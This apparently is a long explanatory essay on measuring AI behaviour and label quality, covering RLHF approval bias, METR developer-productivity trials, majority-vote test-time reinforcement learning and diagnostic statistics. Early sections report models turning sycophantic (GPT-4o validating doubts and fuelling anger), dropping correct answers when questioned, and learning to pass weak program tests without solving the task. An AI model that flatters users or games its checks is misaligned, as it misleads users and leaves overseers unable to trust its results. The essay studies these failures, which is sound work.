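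They tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long document either. This defence has some merit, because many real raters do lack the evidence that would settle a question, and Wen and colleagues measured how their models affected actual people. But their paper doesn't mention these features of the training, and a developer could fix them. The paper is good evidence that approval can mislead when the people giving it can't check the facts, but it doesn't reliably show how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

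### Evidence from chatbots in use

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes further evidence that people reward agreement. In preference data from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing for these preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. Wen and colleagues also cite studies in which people approved flawed replies because they were assertive or long.

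The problem has affected at least one widely used product, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

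Approval also misled OpenAI when it evaluated the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had rated it well in a trial. The case is strong evidence about users' clicks, but weaker evidence about RLHF with paid raters, who can have instructions and time to check. Chandna and colleagues also make this distinction.

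Sycophancy makes it harder for people to correct a model by questioning it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that give up an answer when a person asks them to reconsider. It suggests that training on approval taught them to treat the request as a sign that the answer was wrong, though the researchers couldn't examine the models' internal workings. An observer who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether the model has abandoned it or corrected a mistake.

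### What checked answers leave out

Known answers and program tests cover only part of what users want. A program can pass its tests and still be hard for colleagues to maintain. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, report early evidence that coding agents often got the core function of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. If the reward had depended only on the core function, this work would have counted as finished.

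A model can also pass a faulty check without doing the task. The audit of SWE-bench Pro described earlier found tests that accept incomplete repairs. For their programming task, Wen and colleagues trained a model with a similarly weak check, a reward based on two easy tests out of about 34. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, including new ones that raters made up, but the programs were no more likely to be correct.

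Even a reward like that can raise accuracy at first while overstating it. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct, 30% are wrong but pass the two easy tests, and 50% fail them. The reward is the same for the first two groups, so by the earlier formula training increases both by the same factor. When every program passes, the training score has risen from 50% to 100%, but only 40% of the programs are correct. The result will be worse if wrong programs that pass are easier to learn than correct ones.

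### Developers' estimates and measured time

Companies often evaluate AI tools by asking the people who use them. Researchers can check users' answers about whether a tool saves time by timing their work, as Becker and colleagues did with programmers.

Sixteen experienced developers took part in the study, having worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models from early 2025.

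The estimated effect of AI is

average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

with an adjustment for differences in how hard the tasks were. The table shows what each figure would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
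| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

All three groups were wrong on average, and in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. Experience didn't remove it either, since the developers still believed afterwards that AI had sped them up. The developers' forecasts had correlations of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, so they had a fair idea of which tasks were longer. But a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and has to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Random assignment replaces that guess with a comparison between two similar groups of tasks.

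The developers also supplied the measured times, by logging how long they spent on each task. Screen recordings provided a check, and other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so it is more certain that there was a slowdown than how large it was.

Some developers said that AI made the work less effortful, which is a response that a clock can't overrule.

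The trial also covered only one kind of work at one time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues had 96 Google engineers do the same task in unfamiliar code and timed them using software logs. Those with AI were about 21% faster, though the estimate was imprecise. Becker and colleagues expected that AI might help more with unfamiliar code, so the two trials don't necessarily conflict.

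### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result ruled out a slowdown.

By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it difficult to say how long any one task had taken.

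The missing tasks were probably those where AI would have saved the most time, so the trial is likely to understate the benefit. This resembles verification bias, because the developers' beliefs about AI influenced which tasks METR could measure. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, where AI helps. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence about how much more.

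METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May (METR, 2026). The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI. The median for the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the wording of the question. People may use AI for quick jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done, which increases speed more than value. METR therefore had to decide whether it wanted to measure speed or value even before checking the answers.

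METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey and the trials covered different people and tools, so the trials can't show how far off the other answers were. But a threefold speedup is far larger than anything METR has measured, and the first trial is a reason not to accept it based only on workers' reports.

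### Dividing the reward

A developer who wants replies that are both true and well written can split the reward into a part for each, much as the team in the drug-dose example divided its label. For a question about whether antibiotics cure colds, the developer can check the answers against a medical reference and ask raters which of the correct explanations is kinder or easier to follow.

The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average:

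reward = w × check + (1 − w) × approval

Suppose a false reply fails the check (0) but has an approval score of 0.9, and a true reply passes (1) but has an approval score of 0.4. If the check has a weight w of 0.3 and approval has the remaining 0.7, the false reply scores 0.63 and the true one 0.58, so training favours the false one. The true reply scores higher only if w is more than one third, and w would have to be higher still if raters liked the false reply even more. The GPT-4o update shows how adding an approval signal can upset such a balance.

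For important facts, a safer rule is to give a reply zero if it fails the check and its approval score if it passes. A faulty check would give zero to good replies, so the developer has to test the check first, and a less reliable check should only lower the score. If the check only looks for false statements, a vague reply passes, so the check should require the reply to contain the right fact, in this case that antibiotics don't work on colds.

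Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which reduces the reward for agreement just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief, so a developer who uses this method still needs a way to know which beliefs are false.

Many replies also contain claims that no automatic check covers, and whether those claims are true can affect how much raters like the replies. The developer should have people with the sources and enough time check the claims in a random sample of these replies. If, for example, raters approved 75% of the correct replies and 70% of the wrong ones, their approval barely indicates whether a reply is correct, and the developer should use it only to judge style.

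The developer should repeat the audit on replies from each new version of the model, because training changes the replies that raters see. In the first version of Wen and colleagues' reading task, the raters' specificity was 59% on the original model's replies but 35% by the end of training. The developer should also keep some checks out of training. With 34 tests for a programming problem, it could reward the model on 24 and hold back the other 10. If the model keeps improving on the 24 but not on the 10, it is probably learning to pass those 24 tests without solving the problem, and the developer should stop training and fix the reward.

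## Using votes among models as labels

Answer keys and program tests take work to write, and many questions have neither. A developer can still train a language model on such questions by treating the most common of its own answers as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the training uses the same questions as the test. For each question:

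1. The model writes 64 solutions, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, even if it has less than half the votes.
3. The training program takes 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label, or 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model votes again in the next round.

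This is a verifiable reward with a vote in place of the answer key.

### One update on a question with a wrong majority

Suppose the question is "A car drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?" The right answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends more time at the lower speed. Of ten solutions, six give 50 km/h, three give 48 and one gives 52.

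The pseudo-label is therefore 50. In their main experiments, Zuo and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each reward with the others for the same question. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, give the formula, which apart from a tiny constant is

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. Solutions with the answer 50 get an advantage of 0.82 and all the others get −1.22, so the three correct solutions receive the same penalty as the one with the slip.

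How far one update moves the model depends on the training settings. For simplicity, suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by e^(0.1 × advantage) and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%.

| Updates | Says 50 | Says 48 (right) | Says 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 26.4% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 95.8% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

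If six of the ten solutions had said 48, the same arithmetic would have raised the right answer to 96%.

### The reported gains

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on three sets of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. MATH-500 is the easiest of the mathematics sets, and AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, is the hardest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The number before "B" in a model's name gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

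| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 → 83.4 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 12.9 → 40.2 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8 → 83.2 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 7.9 → 24.0 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 4.6 → 10.0 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training can also make a model more accurate than its own initial majority vote. On AMC, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training were more than 20 points more accurate than the majority vote of its 16 answers before training. On MATH-500, the 7B version trained on votes did almost as well as it did when trained on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so it hadn't merely memorised answers.

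Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. If a lack of mathematical ability had been the main obstacle, it should have done much better on the easy ones. Its solutions to the easy problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct. The model may often have been able to solve these problems already but produced long outputs without a usable answer.

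Results also depend on how well the model suits the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that 30 steps of this training raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.5% on MATH-500, but only from 2.2% to 5.2% on SynLogic, a collection of logic problems. Zuo and colleagues saw one model's accuracy fall slightly on GPQA, while Bai and colleagues raised another model's accuracy on it, that of Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, from 36.4% to 48.5%.

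### Can wrong labels give right rewards?

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain this as a "lucky hit". If the pseudo-label is wrong, a solution with a different wrong answer still correctly gets 0. The pseudo-label is the model's most common answer, which accounted for only 16.6% of the untrained model's solutions on average, so most wrong solutions differed from it.

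Training can make the right answer less likely even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose that of 100 solutions, 16 give the same wrong answer, 8 give the right one and the other 76 give various other wrong answers. The vote rewards only the 16, so the rewards are correct for the 76. But by the GRPO formula, only the 16 have a positive advantage, so the update makes their answer more likely and the others, including the right one, less likely.

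The gains on AIME must therefore come mainly from questions where the leading answer was right, and from habits the model learned on those questions that also help on others. One such habit could be finishing within the length limit.

### How often the leading answer is wrong

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. When they took a simple vote among 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with no further training, the vote was wrong on 35% of MATH-500 problems, 51% of AMC problems and 81% of AIME problems.

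*Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, also says that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines 933 AIME problems from four decades and calls an answer's frequency an imperfect guide to its reliability. Voting is therefore least dependable on hard questions, where developers are most likely to lack an answer key.

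### Right answers that disappear during training

An average score can rise while a model gets worse at particular problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem separately in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They called a problem "degraded" if the model could solve it at first but became less accurate on it during training, and "learned" if the model failed it at first but came to solve it.

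| Model, trained on MATH-500 | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Qwen3-4B had little to lose, because it could already solve 74.4% of the problems reliably.

The losses happened early in training. Among the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start, but almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues call the period before the right answer vanishes the extinction window, and found that models seldom recovered after it.

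Suppose 35% of a model's solutions to the speed question give the answer 50 and 33% give 48. In a vote among 64 solutions, 48 will win about two times in five. The pseudo-label therefore changes often in the first few rounds, but each win makes the winning answer more common. Once 50 has a clear lead, 48 almost never wins.

The exact amount of damage is doubtful because the figures for Llama are inconsistent. Lin and colleagues report that its accuracy on degraded problems fell by 63 percentage points on average. If that happened on 53.8% of the problems, overall accuracy should have dropped by about 34 points, since only the 0.2% of problems in the "learned" group improved. But they report that it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Elsewhere they put the degraded share at 60.2%, which makes the mismatch worse. The loss of right answers is still plausible, because it follows from how the reward works.

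Lin and colleagues use changes in the pseudo-label as a warning, since they can be tracked without the true answers. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while the leading answer keeps changing and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on problems where the leading answer used to change but has settled. With Llama, this cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 59.7%.

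Wang and colleagues also train more cautiously when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

Neither method can detect whether the leading answer is right. If the vote is close and 48 overtakes 50, TTRL-Guard may skip the updates that would have strengthened 48. If 60% of solutions give 50 and 30% give 48, as in the first example, 48 has less than a 1% chance of winning a vote among 64 solutions, so there would be almost no changes in the leading answer to serve as a warning.

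### Checking answers by running code

Liao and colleagues add evidence from outside the vote. For each solution, a second model reads the problem and writes a short Python program to calculate the answer, using the solution only as a hint. If running the program gives the same answer as the solution, the solution counts as verified and gets more than one vote, usually five.

In the speed example, a correct program divides the total distance by the total time and prints 48. The three solutions that give 48 then get 15 votes in total and the six that give 50 get 6, so the right answer becomes the pseudo-label. But the second model writes a new program for each solution and may repeat that solution's mistake. If it wrongly verifies two of the solutions that give 50, that answer gets 14 votes and 48 still wins. If it wrongly verifies three, 50 wins by 18 to 15.

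Such mistakes were common. The small coding model that checked the solutions judged them correctly only 73–75% of the time, and under 40% of those it verified were correct. Its checks can still improve a vote if correct solutions are rarer among those it rejects. Its mistakes explain why giving verified solutions extra votes worked better than discarding all the rest.

The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 after training, and separates the effect of a second model's opinion from the effect of running code.

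| How the training labels were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 15.8% |
| With the opinion of a 1.5B model | 18.3% |
| With code written by the 1.5B model | 20.8% |
| With the opinion of a 7B model | 20.0% |
| With code written by the 7B model | 21.7% |

Half of the 5-point gain with the smaller checker came from running the code. Five points on AIME is only one and a half problems, but Liao and colleagues averaged 16 evaluations, and their method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The same model gained less on easier problems, with 2.0 points on AMC and 1.6 on MATH-500.

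Checking solutions with code also made better use of computing power than collecting more votes. The model reached 20.0% on AIME with 16 solutions per question and code checks, compared with 15.8% with 64 solutions and no checks. Training with the checks used about 60% fewer tokens, even counting those the checker generated.

The checks left most wrong majorities in place. They changed the pseudo-label on 12.9% of MATH-500 problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 5.4% of AIME problems. Even if every change on AIME was a correction, the checks fixed only about one in fifteen of the wrong majorities found in the 16-answer vote. Hard problems are also harder to turn into a correct program.

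A checker that is too weak can make the labels worse. When Liao and colleagues used a 0.5B model to check solutions from another 0.5B model, average accuracy after training was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain voting. The checker often wrote a program that only printed the solution's answer, so the output matched even though the program hadn't calculated anything.

The largest gain was on logic puzzles about two people who each either always lie or always tell the truth. Majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while labels checked with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. Each puzzle has only four possible answers, so wrong solutions are more likely to match than in mathematics, which may be why majority voting lowered accuracy. A solver also tests an answer against every statement in the puzzle, provided the checker has translated the statements correctly.

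### Panels of different models

Developers also use panels of models to grade other models' replies or to label data. Choosing models from several companies seems to help only a little in avoiding one model's habitual mistakes. In the 2026 measurements covered earlier, Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and Hossain and colleagues' three leading models were worth only 1.4.

If those three leading models were each wrong 8% of the time, the correlation of 0.56 between their errors means that whenever one was wrong, a given other model was also wrong about 60% of the time:

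(0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.08 ≈ 0.60

With independent errors, that figure would be 8%. A second opinion therefore gives the least protection in the cases where the first is mistaken.

The argument for variety is partly right. In the earlier shopping study, the correlations were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At those levels, a panel from one family is equivalent to at most 1/0.53, or 1.9, independent votes, however large it is. A panel with one model from each family could be equivalent to up to 1/0.34, or 2.9.

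Adding a different model can correct a particular label only if that model tends to get the right answer where the others don't. Suppose the first model gets 50 in 60% of its solutions to the speed question and 48 in 30%, while a second gets 50 in 20% and 48 in 60%. If both contribute the same number of solutions, 48 leads by 45% to 40%. If a third model, from another company, contributes equally and gets 50 in 55% of its solutions and 48 in 30%, then 50 leads by 45% to 40%, even though the panel is more varied.

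Liao and colleagues give some evidence on whether a different model makes a better checker. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.7% when it wrote the programs that checked its own solutions, and 20.8% when a separate coding model wrote them. The coding model solved only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself, so it wasn't simply supplying answers it already knew. But for the other two models they tested, a separate checker added only 0.2 points. The coding model may also have helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B because it was better at writing programs, not because it made different mistakes.

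Another option is to vary the question instead of the model. Bai and colleagues had a model rewrite each question in several ways and held one vote across all the versions. This and other changes to the training raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 54.0% with the original method to 61.5%. Rewording can help if an unusual phrase caused the mistake. It is less likely to help with the speed question, because the mistake there is averaging the two speeds, and because the model sees the majority's answer while it rewrites the question.

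Variety among the judges may be more useful when a panel's votes serve as a reward. A model in training gains little by padding its answers if only one judge favours long replies, but if all the judges do, training will encourage padding just as it encouraged the answer of 50.

A developer who measures a panel's shared errors on questions with known answers may underestimate them on questions without known answers, which are often harder. The most common answer was wrong more than twice as often on AIME as on the easier MATH-500.

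## What to do when no trustworthy measurement exists

A team without a trustworthy measurement can still look for errors in its majority labels. The methods below are listed roughly in order, from those that can reveal a mistake every rater makes to those that show only where raters disagree.

### Waiting for an outcome

Sometimes the team only has to wait for a trustworthy measurement. A broken wrist bone that doesn't show on the first X-ray often shows on another about two weeks later, once it has begun to heal. The team could correct a label by inviting the patient back, even if every rater had missed the fracture.

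The team should decide beforehand which outcome counts and how long to wait for it. Somebody who doesn't know the majority label should then record the outcome for every patient. This works only if the outcome depends on the target and nothing else changes it in the meantime. For example, a patient might fall again during a two-week wait. Treatment is a bigger problem, because surgeons usually remove a growth that doctors have called cancerous, so nobody finds out whether it would have spread.

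Missing outcomes cause verification bias. Suppose the majority calls 800 wrists unbroken, but 40 of them are broken. If 36 of those 40 patients come back because the wrist still hurts, and only 152 of the other 760 do, then 19% of the returning patients have a fracture, nearly four times the true rate of 5% among all 800. The team should therefore follow up a random sample of the patients who stayed away.

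Predictions are easier to check, since the result usually becomes public. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked 309 people to predict American elections five days before the vote in 2018. The majority picked the winner in 87 of 110 races. But an outcome doesn't show what was likely beforehand, so an upset doesn't make a label wrong if the label is meant to record which candidate was the favourite.

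### Planting examples with a known answer

A team can also mix examples whose answers it already knows into the raters' work. To test people who label texts as written by a person or by a model, it can commission texts of both kinds. To test whether reviewers notice faults in programs, it can insert 50 faults itself. The share of planted faults that reviewers miss estimates the share of similar faults they miss elsewhere. This includes faults that every reviewer misses, because the answers didn't come from a vote.

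Guo's November 2026 audit of vision benchmarks shows how much this can change a result. One volunteer judged whether the labels of 400 images from two difficult benchmarks, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard, were right. Guo hid 30 control images among them, half with correct labels and half with wrong ones. The volunteer never called a correct label wrong, but reached a verdict on 14 of the wrong labels and called 4 of them (29%) correct.

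Nothing else in the volunteer's answers pointed to this problem. Guo had also shown 20 of the images twice. The volunteer gave a verdict both times on 12 of them, and the two verdicts always matched. The answers were perfectly reliable by that test, but the volunteer still missed more than a quarter of the planted errors.

The volunteer called 41% of the labels wrong in the part of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet. If the volunteer noticed only 10 of every 14 wrong labels, and never called a correct label wrong, the Rogan-Gladen formula puts the true share at 0.41/(10/14), or 57%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, mostly because 14 planted errors are too few to estimate the volunteer's miss rate precisely. A useful correction would need a few hundred.

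Guo took the controls' answers from two earlier human relabelling projects, using only images on which both agreed. The projects disagreed on 14% of the whole collection, so the controls were probably easier than average, and the volunteer may have missed more than 29% of the errors elsewhere. If both projects made the same mistake as the volunteer, the controls would not have revealed it.

Some of the benchmark's images come from ObjectNet, whose labels are known by construction because they depend on how the photographs were taken, not on what viewers see in them. The volunteer called 66% of these labels wrong, and the correction raises that figure to 92%, which is hard to believe. Guo suggests that some of the objects may have been unrecognisable. The ObjectNet team may know what is in a picture that nobody else can make out, so raters need a way to say that they can't tell.

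Planted examples also have to resemble the real ones. Guo tested two language models as judges on difficult ImageNet images, and together they found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, the models found only 1 of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer had found. A correction based on the first test would have made ImageNet-A's labels look almost perfect. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt in *CleanPatrick* about the common practice of inserting artificial errors into a dataset, since nobody knows how closely these errors imitate real ones.

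Gröger and colleagues had 933 medical crowd workers look for problems, including wrong diagnoses, in a collection of 16,577 skin photographs. They used a few hundred "gold-standard" examples for each task to train the workers and remove those who were careless. Three dermatologists provided the examples for wrong diagnoses. Such examples can help identify inattentive workers, but if the dermatologists share a mistake, the workers learn it from the feedback.

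Examples with trusted answers can help a team choose its raters. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, a simple vote was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Selecting the people who had done best in training and giving their votes more weight raised the vote's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points.

### Combining several imperfect tests

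Suppose a team wants to label recordings of coughs by whether the patient has a certain infection. A blood test finds 80% of infections and a swab finds 70%, and each wrongly flags 10% of people without it. Neither test is accurate enough to serve as the reference on its own. A composite reference standard combines both results into one label by a fixed rule. If the tests' errors are independent, the possible rules compare as follows.

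| Rule for "infected" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test positive | 80% | 90% |
| Swab positive | 70% | 90% |
| Either positive | 94% | 81% |
| Both positive | 56% | 99% |

The best rule depends on which mistake is worse and on how common the infection is. At a clinic where 40% of patients are infected, 77% of those who test positive under the "either" rule have the infection. At a clinic where 10% are infected, only 35% of those who test positive have it.

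The team has to choose the rule before comparing the results with its raters' labels, or it could pick whichever rule makes the labels look best. It should also give both tests to everyone, or to a random sample, instead of saving the second test for awkward cases. It must leave the majority label out of the composite, because a label that helps set the standard will agree with it too often.

No rule can find an infection that both tests miss. Suppose a fifth of infections are so mild that each test is positive no more often than in healthy people, and the figures above apply only to the rest. The "either" rule then finds 79% of infections instead of 94%.

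### Estimating error rates without a standard

The table above assumes the tests' error rates are known, but measuring them normally requires a better test, which this team doesn't have. A latent class model instead estimates the error rates from the pattern of results, treating each patient's true state as a hidden variable. The Dawid-Skene algorithm does this for raters. Hui and Walter devised a version for two tests given in two populations.

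Suppose the team gives both tests to 1,000 patients at each of two clinics.

| | Both positive | Only blood test positive | Only swab positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 230 | 150 | 110 | 510 |
| Clinic B | 65 | 105 | 95 | 735 |

There are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the share of patients infected at each clinic. If p is the share infected, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of tests 1 and 2, the chance that both tests are positive is

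Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains. With 40% infected at clinic A, this is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.23, which matches the 230 patients in the table. Similar formulas cover the other columns. The original error rates, with 40% infected at clinic A and 10% at clinic B, reproduce the whole table. The only other solution is a mirror image in which both tests do worse than chance, so the team can reject it.

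Each clinic supplies three independent facts, because its four counts must add up to 1,000, so two clinics supply just enough for six unknowns. In general, R tests require at least R/(2^(R − 1) − 1) populations, according to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*. With three tests, one population is enough. The team could use the doctors' majority label for each cough as the third test, provided that the doctors hadn't seen the other results.

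The method also makes three assumptions:

- The infection is more common in one population than in the other. Otherwise the second population adds no new information. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock, planned to treat slaughtered and live animals as two populations. The researchers found similar infection rates in both and had to combine them.
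- Each test is equally accurate in both populations. This fails if, for example, one clinic sees its patients later in the illness, when the infection is easier to detect.
- The tests make independent errors, as the Dawid-Skene algorithm assumes that raters do.

Independence is often the hardest condition to meet. In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, the researchers couldn't assume it for two of their four tests on sheep and goats, because both measured the same biological process. They added terms to the model to allow for correlated errors between those two tests. Estimating these extra terms requires more data or more outside knowledge.

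*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) warns that ignoring such dependence can bias the estimates of both accuracy and infection rates. The mild infections from the earlier example show how hard the dependence can be to notice. Suppose clinic A has 100 of them besides its 400 ordinary infections, and clinic B has 25 besides its 100. Mild infections produce the same test results as no infection, so the table doesn't change. The model still estimates that 40% of clinic A's patients and 10% of clinic B's are infected, when the true figures are 50% and 12.5%. It also estimates the blood test's sensitivity as 80%, when it is 66%.

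*Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* reports that the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends latent class models for validating tests. It also cautions that the estimates always depend to some extent on the choice of model. Before fitting the model, a team should therefore use its knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones might fail together.

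### Asking raters to predict the vote

Even when there is no other test, the raters may know something that their votes don't show. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

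Rutchick and colleagues give an example. Is Reno, Nevada, east or west of Los Angeles? Nevada is mostly east of California, so suppose 70% of people say "east". Reno is in fact about 86 miles further west. The people who say "east" expect only 10% to say "west". The 30% who say "west" know that few people are aware of this, and expect 15% to agree with them. The average prediction for "west" is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 15% = 11.5%

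Since 30% actually say "west", it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is right.

Weighting votes by confidence can't do the same job. Prelec and colleagues show this with a model of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The people in the model reason perfectly. They know what share would say "yes" if each claim were true and what share would if it were false, but they don't know whether it is true.

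| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Would say "yes" if the claim were true | 95% | 67% |
| Would say "yes" if the claim were false | 67% | 17% |
| Actually say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

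The votes and confidence levels are identical for both questions, so no rule based on those alone could get both right. The predictions differ because people who are unsure whether a claim is true predict a share between the values in the first two rows. The actual share is at one end of that range, so the right answer always gets more votes than predicted.

This method also did better than majority voting when tested on real people, making 21.3% fewer errors across 490 questions. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split close to 50:50. Predictions like these make the method behave like an ordinary vote.

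A test on art prices shows how the surprisingly popular method can correct a shared error. Dealers and other professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to guess low. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias.

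The method also did better than majority voting when 25 dermatologists judged photographs of 80 biopsied skin growths. Teams that label medical images could therefore try it, though one small study isn't enough to rely on it.

### When the surprisingly popular answer is wrong

Rutchick and colleagues tested the method on sports results and elections, where they could later check every prediction against the outcome. The table compares the method's share of correct predictions with that of the statistical forecasting site FiveThirtyEight.

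| Who predicted what | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, football | 54% | 51% | 62% |
| Students with high scores on a football quiz | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| Online workers, elections | 79% | 80% | 86% |
| Workers who called themselves experts | 77% | 72% | 86% |
| Workers with high scores on a politics quiz | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Mostly basketball fans, basketball | 66% | 67% | 68% |

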